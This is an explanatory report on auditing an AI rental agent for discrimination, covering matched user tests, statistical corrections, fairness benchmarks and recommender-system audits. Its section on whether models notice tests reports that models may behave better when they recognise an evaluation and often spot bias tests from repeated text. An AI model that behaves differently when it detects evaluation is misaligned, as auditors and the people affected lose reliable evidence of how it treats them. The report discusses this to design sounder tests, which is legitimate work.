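Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has also removed most of its rules on style. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted material, including passages on kindness and loving humanity, was about more than style. The change leaves investigators fewer written standards for tone, so a company that cares about tone will have to write its own.

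According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's Spec, which remains a set of principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to turn into pass-or-fail checks, but a trait such as fairness shows over many conversations, which is arguably closer to what a test for cumulative effects is meant to measure. Both documents describe how models are intended to behave, so an investigator still has to establish what a model does in practice.

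### A list that starts from the housing studies

Hanson and colleagues emailed landlords, and Turner and colleagues ran housing tests. Their studies already show much of what to record: the wording and timing of replies, offers of viewings, requests for references, and the homes each person heard about. Both teams relied mainly on features that are easy to count, and neither needed to know what a landlord was thinking.

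An AI agent's choices fall into five categories: tone and hedging, response speed, routing and escalation, what it mentions and in what order, and follow-up or requests for more information. The investigator can list the choices in a grid, with a row for each step from the first reply to the completed application and a column for each category. Some cells will be empty.

Omissions are easy to overlook because a log of messages contains only what the agent sent. To find them, the investigator also needs a record of the options the agent had at the time, such as the flats on the market or the free viewing times.

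Each action on the list should come with a plausible explanation of how it could lead to the outcome, such as "The reply took a day, so she rented elsewhere." If nobody can explain how an action could do so, it can be left off the list for now.

### Tone and hedging

The investigator should record greetings, words of encouragement, hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and whether the agent made a definite proposal or a vague offer. A cool or doubtful message can affect the outcome if the reader decides she is unwelcome or the flat is unsuitable, and stops writing.

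*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* tested whether a model's tone changes with the user's identity. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B 30 requests for career advice. Each request began with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". They varied age, gender and nationality to create eight identities and kept everything else the same. The models had to answer in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words. A program counted words from fixed lists, including 18 markers of hedging, and measured how positive the language was.

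Neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused any request, so an audit of refusals would have found no difference between groups. But GPT-4 hedged more with young men than with older US-born women. Its hedging averaged 0.73 for young US-born men, 0.77 for young immigrant men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Both differences were medium-sized by the usual conventions (0.50 and 0.41 standard deviations) and significant at the 5% level. Llama hedged less overall, but it used less positive language with older immigrant women than with young immigrant men.

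The differences are tiny in absolute terms. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it reports matches a multiple of 1/30, as it would if hedging words were simply counted and averaged over 30 answers. If the figures are counts, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words across all its answers to young US-born men and 12 across those to older US-born women. Even if they are rates, the gap is about half a word per answer.

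It may also be due to chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model, or 224 comparisons in all, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 11 would pass the 5% threshold even if the models treated everyone alike. They collected only one answer per request and identity, so they could not measure the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when the same request is repeated. They describe the results as a source of hypotheses.

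Both models date from 2024, and few users state their age, gender and nationality in one sentence. Age may also be a fair reason to change career advice, since a cautious "you might consider" could suit someone with less experience. The study didn't measure whether people would act differently after reading a more hedged answer. It does show that tone still needs checking even when a model answers everyone, and its word counts would take little compute to run on the rental agent's logs.

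### Response speed

A language model usually writes a reply in seconds, so long delays tend to come from the system around it. For example, a message might wait for human approval, translation or an extra identity check. The log should therefore show when the enquiry arrived, when the agent finished its draft and when the message went out. The investigator should time the first message that answers the enquiry, not an automatic acknowledgement. She should also look at the slowest replies separately, because an average delay of 40 minutes could mean that everyone waited 40 minutes, or that most people had no wait and a few waited two days.

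Speed matters most when others are competing for the same thing. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, AI agents acting for customers looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and other AI agents made offers for the businesses. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest advantage in their results is 4.5-fold. It occurred when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

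The paper concludes that the agents accepted the first adequate offer without really comparing it with others, and that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their service. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may wait to compare more offers. The experiment compared businesses, so it provides no evidence that an agent replies faster to one group of users than to another.

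It does show how a short delay can decide an outcome. Suppose the landlord accepts the first adequate application, as the simulated buyers accepted the first adequate offer. If the rental agent sends minority enquirers the form a day later, they lose flats they would otherwise have got, even though everyone receives the same form. Most of this harm would disappear if the landlord waited a week and compared all the applications. The 39-minute advantage that human landlords gave white names could therefore matter a good deal in a fast market, even if it is harmless in a slow one.

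### Routing and escalation

An agent often passes a request on to a human colleague, another department, a web form or a second agent. For each transfer, the log should show the destination, the reason, the waiting time and what information went with the request. A transfer to a person can help or hurt the applicant. A lettings manager who can waive a rule might approve an application that would otherwise fail, while a shared inbox might delay it for a week. The investigator therefore has to compare both how often each group was transferred and what happened afterwards.

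The atlas of everyday bias (November 2026) contains some indirect evidence. In the cases already described, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels less often. In another, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. An agent that made such assumptions about a real user might text a plumber without asking for a written estimate, to use one of Alexander and colleagues' examples.

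The atlas was built in a way that is sensible for finding disparities but doesn't estimate how common they are. The researchers took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired them with race, gender identity or political ideology, which gave 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable actions, then played 20 different characters from each group. The researchers dropped situations that showed a gap below 12 percentage points in an early trial, and kept those whose full results passed the 5% significance threshold. The model could rewrite failed situations up to three times, and was told how the last attempt had scored. The ratio of the 506 resulting cases to the 804 combinations therefore mostly reflects how hard the researchers searched.

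The agents also played these people rather than working for them. A model told to be a Native American man has to imagine what he would do, while an agent working for a Native American user may have to guess who she is and can ask what she prefers. The characters were also unrealistically uniform, with every member of at least one group making the same choice in 48.6% of the cases.

Neither the atlas nor *Magentic Marketplace* measured how a working agent routes or delays requests from different groups of users. They give the letting company reason to examine its own transfers, but little basis for predicting what it will find.

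### What the agent mentions, and in what order

At the time of each reply, the investigator should save the full list of suitable options, then mark which ones the agent mentioned, in what order and with what description. The record should also include each option's price and any extra profit or commission the company would earn from it. Leaving out an option directly affects the outcome, because a person can't rent a flat that she never hears about. The US housing tests found a gap between Black and white renters in the flats they were told about.

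The order of a list can also affect which option the reader chooses, though the effect depends on the reader. Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders and recorded which one the customer's agent chose. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. List order therefore had little effect on some models that strongly preferred the first offer to arrive. These results are weak evidence about human readers, who may well stop at the first flat that looks good enough.

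Counting the options isn't enough either. When the number of search results in the same study rose from 3 to 100, the benefit customers got from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. If a rental agent sends one group three well-chosen flats and another group a list of 40, the second group gets more information but perhaps worse service. The record should therefore include how many of the flats met the enquirer's stated needs.

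### Follow-up and requests for information

Follow-up includes reminders, help with a form and messages to someone who has stopped replying. Requests for information include questions about what the person needs and demands for documents. The investigator should record how many times the agent wrote again, how long it waited, what it asked for and who sent the last message. People who need a nudge drop out when there is too little follow-up, and others drop out when they get tired of supplying documents.

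The complaints study by Ng and colleagues shows that agents often ask too few questions. Their simulated customers revealed the facts gradually, as real ones do. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply, when it had heard only about 19% of the relevant information. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. The agents handled complaints better when they had the whole story at the start. A conversation could be polite throughout and still make little progress, and a supervisor skimming for rudeness would miss this.

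The customer's manner also changed the agents' behaviour. They tended to wait and let the conversation drift when the customer was passive, and to give way too easily when the customer was aggressive. Ng and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, and their customers were simulated. But if the rental agent behaves the same way, and enquirers from one group more often write short, deferential messages, that group will get less help even though the agent never reacts to a name. The difference fails the test of legitimacy, because being quiet doesn't mean a person wants the flat any less.

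A written, step-by-step guide to handling complaints raised GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5. A guide that also included examples of past cases raised it only to 3.58, perhaps because the model reconciled the steps and the examples poorly. A fixed list of questions for every enquirer would also make the letting company's logs easier to compare.

### The rental agent's list

The table below lists ten small actions that can lead to the outcome, which is a lease within 90 days on a flat that meets the enquirer's stated needs. The examples of legitimate differences are suggestions, and the company should decide which differences are legitimate before it looks at any results. The company should update the list whenever it gives the agent a new tool or instruction, since either can create new choices for the agent.

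| Small action | What to record | How it could cost someone a suitable lease | A legitimate difference | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tone:** warmth and hedging | Greetings, encouragement, hedging words | She feels unwelcome and stops writing | A formal reply to a formal message | Hanson and colleagues; Amiri-Margavi and colleagues |
| **Tone:** invitation to view | A fixed time or a vague offer | She never books a viewing | She asked to suggest a time herself | Hanson and colleagues |
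| **Speed:** first useful reply | Time from enquiry to an answer | She rents elsewhere, or the flat goes | All night-time enquiries wait until morning | Hanson and colleagues |
| **Speed:** sending the form | Time from viewing to form | The landlord accepts an earlier application | She asked for time to think | Bansal and colleagues, for competing businesses |
| **Routing:** passing the case on | Destination, reason, wait and result | Her request sits in a shared inbox | She asked to speak to a person | None from the studies above |
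| **Routing:** choice of channel | Phone, text or form, and any written record | She can't prove that she applied | She chose the channel | Alexander and colleagues, for characters played by a model |
| **Mention:** flats listed | Suitable flats that day, those shown, order, price and profit | She never hears of a flat she could afford | A budget or access need that she stated | Turner and colleagues |
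| **Mention:** main suggestion | Whether advice on benefits replaces a viewing | She gets the advice but no invitation | She asked about benefits first | Dwork and Ilvento, in theory |
| **Follow-up:** reminders | Number, timing and who wrote last | She misses the viewing or lets the matter drop | She asked for no more messages | Ng and colleagues, for passive customers |
| **Follow-up:** documents | What the agent asks for, when, and any help | She gives up on the application | Proof of income that fits her kind of work | Hanson and colleagues, who found no significant overall gap |

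## Testing an agent with matched users

Each of the ten small actions on the rental agent's list could keep someone from getting a flat. A matched test can show whether the agent performs these actions differently for different people.

### The steps of a matched test

1. Write the cases. A rental case consists of a budget, a moving date, a list of needs and a first message.
2. Make versions of each case that differ in one signal, such as the enquirer's name, her dialect or a trait that she states.
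3. Run each version through the whole process, until the enquirer completes an application or gives up.
4. Repeat each version several times with nothing changed, to measure the noise floor.
5. Score every small action on the list, and the final outcome, in every run.
6. Test whether the versions differ by more than the noise would produce.
7. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

The wording of a case can reveal the trait being tested. Alexander and colleagues banned such hints from their atlas of everyday bias. For example, they excluded a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products" from the comparisons by race because it could link race with foreignness. Two researchers then tried to guess the trait from each situation alone. The team reviewed 40 suspect situations together and dropped 26.

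Changing a dialect or writing style is harder than changing a name, because the rewritten request must still mean exactly the same thing. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested email assistants on requests rewritten in several styles and varieties of English. They used automatic checks to reject any version that dropped a number, changed the request or missed the intended style. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, also discarded altered call transcripts whose meaning had changed. Adapting messages from people who speak a dialect is safer than having a language model write them. Models often get the grammar wrong and reinforce stereotypes when they attempt African American Vernacular English, according to earlier research summarised in *Evaluating the Usage of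 African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026).

Every run should start with the same flats, the same free viewing times and an empty memory. Otherwise, one test enquirer may take the Saturday slot that the agent would have offered to the next. If the real system has a queue for human approval, the test system needs one too.

A program can score most of the agent's actions, for example by measuring how many hours it took to reply or what share of the suitable flats it mentioned. If a person or another model has to judge the tone, the tester should hide the enquirer's name, because the judge may be biased too.

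Ten small actions and three pairs of groups make 30 comparisons, which would produce 1.5 false alarms on average at the 5% threshold if the groups didn't really differ. A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were involved. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/30, the second with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on. She accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the four smallest p-values were 0.0004, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01, and no later one passed, she would accept three. On average, no more than about 5% of the results she accepts will be false alarms. The final outcome should have a separate test, chosen before she sees any data.

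### AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) applied matched testing to three decisions: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan, or escalate a patient in an emergency department. They wrote 48 short profiles with no name, pronoun, age or location. Each profile appeared under six names, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models received one version at a time and returned a yes or no and a score, which for job candidates ran from 0 to 100.

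The models worked under five sets of instructions. Under the simplest, they decided directly. Under another, they reasoned step by step first; under a third, they acted out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic; and under a fourth, they could say that they wanted one more piece of information. Morla and colleagues present these four as increasing levels of agency. The fifth set was a control, with the same length as the step-by-step instructions but no request for reasoning.

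But every condition uses a single model call. One model plays both sides of the debate, and its requests for more information go unanswered. The benchmark therefore can't show whether bias accumulates over several steps, and in the rental example it would test only one reply.

Four models made 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Repeating identical calls was essential because Haiku gave a different score on about two thirds of repeats. Even Llama, set to always pick the most likely next word, changed its score in 2.7% of cases.

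### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

For each profile, Morla and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest to measure their spread. In an early draft, they compared this range with the difference between two runs of the same profile under the same name. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 even without bias.

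The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of draws, because more draws give more chances of an extreme one. If you roll two fair dice many times, the average difference between them is about 1.9. If you roll six, the average difference between the highest and the lowest is about 4.1, even though all the dice are alike. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average range is 1.13 standard deviations for two draws and 2.53 for six, or about 2.25 times as large.

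The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If the chance of a yes is *p* regardless of the user's name, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Six runs agree only if all are yes or all are no, so the probability of at least one disagreement is 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶. With *p* = 0.1, these probabilities are 18% and 47%, a ratio of 2.6.

For scores of any kind, the expected range across *k* groups is

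E(Rₖ) = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

where F(x) is the probability that a score is *x* or lower. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the scores fall on both sides of *x*, and adding this up over all values of *x* gives the range. The table shows how much larger than a two-run difference the range would be if there were no bias.

| Number of groups | Scores on a bell curve | Yes-or-no decisions, 10% yes |
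|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

An investigator can correct for this by dividing the ratio by the factor in the table or, better, by comparing the range across six names with the range across six draws of the noise between identical runs. Among 40 combinations of model, domain and instructions, 32 were above the noise floor with the uncorrected method and 10 with the corrected one. Most of those 10 involved Llama, whose identical runs vary so little that its noise floor is near zero and the ratio becomes unreliable.

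### Small effects in an unexpected direction

The corrected range can still miss a small shift that keeps recurring in the same direction. To look for one, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six name labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones. (They used group averages because shuffling the labels leaves each profile's highest and lowest scores unchanged.)

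Of the 34 combinations that entered this test, four remained significant after correction, all in hiring. The group differences were small, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between identical calls. The highest- and lowest-scoring groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale. White men's names scored lowest in all four, the opposite of what most studies of this kind are designed to find. In one combination, Sonnet advanced 50% of the candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates is 77%, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

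This is thin evidence for a general pattern. Two other combinations narrowly missed significance, but white men's names scored lowest in one and Black men's names scored lowest in the other, which had the widest gap in the study. The number of significant results also depended on how the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They changed their plan after noticing that it would count some data twice. Four results were significant under the new rule, while six would have been under the original wording and three under a stricter method. Bias did not rise steadily as the instructions became more elaborate, but every condition used a single call, so this is weak evidence that bias would not build up in agents that take many steps.

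*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used the benchmark's public profiles to test five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated profiles with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale. Morla and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one is tiny and could be due to chance.

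A test that finds no bias is informative only if it could have found some. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in some of their data to check whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not tell gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. They also caught an error in their own matching. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than white names, but a scheduling fault had paired the Black names with weaker applications. The gap vanished once every name group had the same mix of applications. An investigator testing the rental agent should plant gaps and check that the applications are evenly matched before trusting a result, whether or not it shows bias.

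### How many users a test needs

Investigators usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% threshold and two groups of separate users, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where *d* is the gap in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of users. A yes-or-no outcome with a success rate near 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gap of one percentage point is a *d* of 0.02.

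| Difference to detect | *d* | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 50% and 49% | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| Success rates of 50% and 45% | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| A shift of 0.05 in one action | 0.05 | 6,270 |
| The sum of 100 such actions, independent noise | 0.50 | 63 |
| The sum of 100 such actions, noise correlated at 0.25 | 0.10 | 1,600 |

A shift in an agent's behavior is often much easier to detect in the total over many actions than in any one action. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in the warmth of a single message takes thousands of users, but detecting it in the total over a hundred messages may take only 63. Even if the correlation between messages is 0.25, testing the total takes about a quarter as many users as testing a single message.

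The invented rental figures show the same advantage on a smaller scale. Detecting the gap at the first step, which 72.5% of one group and 68.9% of the other pass, takes about 2,470 enquirers per group. Detecting the gap in completed applications (20% against 15.5%) takes about 1,130 per group. But detecting the gap in the share who get a flat (8% against 6.2%) takes about 3,190, because the landlord's choice adds chance variation without widening the relative gap.

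Adding up an agent's actions can also hide a gap in one of them. Suppose that one of 100 actions has a gap of 0.5 and the others have none. Testing that action takes 63 users per group, while testing the sum takes 6,270 if the noise is independent across actions. An investigator should therefore test the final outcome first and then each action on the list, even if the outcome shows no gap.

Matching reduces all these numbers because each case serves as its own comparison. If differences between cases account for 80% of the variation in an action, a matched test can detect a shift of 0.05 with about 1,250 pairs instead of 6,270 users per group. In AgentFairBench, differences between profiles accounted for at least 77% of the variation in scores, though the researchers deliberately mixed strong and weak profiles. Matching should also lower the correlation between actions, because matched enquirers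 send the same first message.

Running the same case more times reduces only the agent's own noise, so even a thousand runs of one enquiry wouldn't show how the agent handles the next. To detect a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one of six groups, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs per name, which would succeed 97% of the time. Fifty profiles with two runs per name would do as well for about the same cost, but the third run gives a better estimate of the noise floor. Cost is seldom an obstacle for such short tests, since 1,080 calls to Haiku cost about $2.20, though whole rental conversations would cost more.

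### What a name signals besides race

Most matched tests use names because people give one in almost every application or email. But a name also suggests class, age and where someone was born. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names from their benchmark. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time. They also judged Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings and white names in none, and assumed people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings. A gap in how an agent treats these names could therefore be a response to class or immigration status.

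White men's names may also have scored low because they were hard to pronounce. The volunteers found them harder to say than most, with Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, white men's names still scored lowest in three of the four combinations. Five names per group are too few to fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names. A rental test should use more names and drop each in turn to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

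*Testing discrimination in practice* describes the best-known study of this kind, which raised the same problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. Critics asked whether employers were reacting to perceived class or to unfamiliar names rather than race. The chapter notes that such reactions would be no more acceptable morally, and that a name swap tests only whether a decision-maker uses the trait directly. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave both applicants in each pair the same neighbourhood, so their comparison would have missed an employer who rejected applicants because of their address.

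Stating the trait gives a stronger signal but makes the message less natural. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion or a tenancy, and swapped the labels to balance qualifications. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's gender, and 54.1% when they gave only names. Few people asking about a flat state their gender or race, so a test with names alone is closer to the rental agent's ordinary work.

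A test that varies only the users' names would not detect whether the agent gives worse service to people who write in a second language. To test for both, the investigator can make four versions of each case, pairing a majority or minority name with fluent or second-language writing. The investigator can then see whether the agent reacts to the name, the writing or a particular combination.

### Writing style and real people

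*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) recommends matched tests of dialect because dialect can change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary differences in style can have large effects too. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7% of 50 conversations that required tools. Indirect requests, which hint at a need instead of stating it, lowered this rate by 22.4 percentage points, and formal requests by 13.9. The agent mostly left out actions it should have taken and didn't take more wrong ones. Synthetic Singapore English reduced success on all three sets of tasks and Indian English on two, though these results are less certain because the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

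The rental agent might skip offering a viewing to users who write "I was wondering if anything might be free in May". If people from one group write this more often, that group could get fewer viewings. A matched test can measure how the agent responds to the sentence, but the company would have to check its records to find out who writes it.

A test of a whole conversation also needs somebody to answer the agent. A fixed script can't respond to what the agent writes, so testers often have another language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with real people on 18 retail tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard or cancelling an order. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.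 The second rate is 78% of the first, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

The simulated users also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success with real and simulated users at each level. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent served the second group worst, and a company that tested only with simulated users would have had the least accurate results for that group.

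Different people wrote different messages, so this was not a matched test. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the others were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from race. The agent saw codes instead of names, so any difference had to come from what people typed. Some of the gap may reflect how participants handled the artificial tasks. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with real people and attributed 62% of the failures mainly to the user. But real customers also misunderstand things, and an agent that handles misunderstandings badly will serve some groups worse than others. The gap could be much larger or smaller with a newer model.

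Better models don't reliably make better simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information early, showed little frustration and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people objected.

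Such patience could ruin a test of the rental agent. A simulated enquirer who never gives up will answer a vague invitation, attend the viewing and find the missing payslip, so the test will miss the way dropouts compound from one step to the next. The tester can make simulated enquirers drop out at rates taken from the company's records, if these show how people responded to each kind of message. She should also have real people work through a smaller set of the same cases.

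### Whether the model notices the test

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values affect their answers and found that telling a model that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias. When not told, most models showed few clear signs of suspecting a test, though Kimi and Qwen mentioned being evaluated in a significant share of their answers.

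Whether a model recognises a bias test depends heavily on the test's format. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received and asked what the requests were for. When a request contained identical applications under different names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have recognised the test from the repeated text. They volunteered this answer for 2% of the sets in which the applications also differed in quality, and for none of the requests containing a single application.

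The way an investigator asks whether a model recognized a test also affects the answer. When the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, models picked it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets that contained no comparison between groups. The option itself evidently prompted many of these answers. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

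Side-by-side tests have other problems. In Rozado's study, models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, and position affected their choices more than gender did. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, though their test allowed ties. Only in hiring could they rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

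The rental agent answers one person at a time, so the test should present one enquiry at a time. The tester can send the enquiries through the company's usual channel, spread them over several days among ordinary ones, and vary the cases enough that no two consecutive messages look alike. If the agent keeps a memory across enquirers, she should run each matched version on a separate copy of the agent, so that no copy has a record of the other versions.

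## What audits of recommender systems teach

A matched test follows invented enquirers for a few days or weeks, so it can't show how months of small choices affect real people. The best evidence of those longer-term effects comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees. Ranking one video above another is a small action, much like the rental agent's choice of which flat to mention first, and a recommender makes thousands of these choices for each user.

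A single recommendation has little effect, and even a whole sitting of them may not have much. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants chose up to five YouTube videos in a row. Some were offered mostly videos from the political side they had just watched, and others were offered an even mix. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' political attitudes.

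A feed can change much faster than the person using it. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues used bots that rewatched and liked every video about their topic, gaming or food, and followed its creator. TikTok began showing the gaming bots many more gaming videos after about 66 videos on average, and the food bots more food videos after about 140. At 30 seconds each, 140 videos take little more than an hour. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos the gaming bots saw were about gaming.

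It is harder to find out what such a feed does to someone over months, because that person is also making choices. Similarly, when an enquirer stops writing to the rental agent, it is hard to tell from the logs how much the agent's behaviour contributed.

### What each audit design can show

Researchers have developed several ways to study recommenders, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent.

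| Design | What it can show | What it misses | Equivalent for the rental agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets: automated accounts that pose as users | How the feed responds to one signal | Realistic behaviour, and what users would have chosen anyway | Invented enquirers |
| Viewing records from real users | What people watched over months | What would have happened with a different feed | Logs of past cases |
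| Two feeds for the same user | What the ranking adds and removes at one moment | What the feed does to the user | The flats mentioned, beside all the suitable ones |
| Bots that copy a real user's history, then follow recommendations | Where the system leads from a given starting point | How earlier recommendations shaped that history | A copy of the agent with one enquirer's history |
| Randomised field experiments | Changes in what people do and believe | Very small effects, and effects on people outside the experiment | Two versions of the agent, assigned to new enquirers at random |

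Sock-puppet audits give researchers the most control, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose a bot clicks on every top recommendation and ends up watching partisan videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that this doesn't show that the recommender made viewing more partisan, because a similar user who ignored the recommendations might have watched even more partisan videos.

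Real users can also request their records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donate them to researchers. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, consider these records the most natural evidence of behaviour, but researchers can't use them to test a scenario of their choice. Some platforms let researchers download posts through a data interface, which shows what is on the platform but not how the algorithm selects from it.

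Comparing two feeds for the same person holds that person's tastes constant. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts were more visible in the algorithmic feeds, whatever the user's politics. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, replied to it or shared its posts. The algorithm may therefore have favoured a style of posting more than a political side.

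An adjustment like this can explain a gap without making it harmless. Enquirers who get less help from the rental agent because they write short messages still miss out on flats.

Users' actions can also be a poor guide to what they want. Research on X (formerly Twitter) found that its algorithm promoted posts that conflicted with users' values. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the researchers suggest this may happen because people argue with posts they dislike, and the system treats their replies as engagement. A letting company could make a similar mistake by counting long conversations as successes, when an enquirer may have written five times because nobody answered her question.

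### Bots that copy a real user

Hosseinmardi and colleagues set out to separate the recommender's influence from users' own choices. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and had four bots watch the same 60 videos that a real user had watched. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The other three followed a fixed rule: pick the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the home page. The researchers scored each video's political slant and calculated

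preference = slant of the user's own path − slant of the rule-following path

A positive result means that the user watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have led to.

The team did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from the small minority of heavy far-right viewers. The result was positive under all three rules. The paths barely differed for centrist users, but for far-right viewers the recommendations led to noticeably more moderate videos. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

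Users had probably found some of those first 60 videos, and some of the next 60, through earlier recommendations, so part of what the formula counts as preference may be a taste that the recommender helped to form. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The study is therefore good evidence about where YouTube leads someone with a given history, but much weaker evidence about how that person came to have that history.

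A second experiment measured how long old behaviour continues to affect recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. The sidebar recommendations lost their slant within about 30 videos. The home page changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history made the home page change even more slowly but had no effect on the sidebar.

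An agent could be similarly uneven. It might adapt at once within a conversation but keep using an old note from its memory, such as the one about the man who once turned down an expensive flat. An investigator should test the current conversation and the stored memory separately.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

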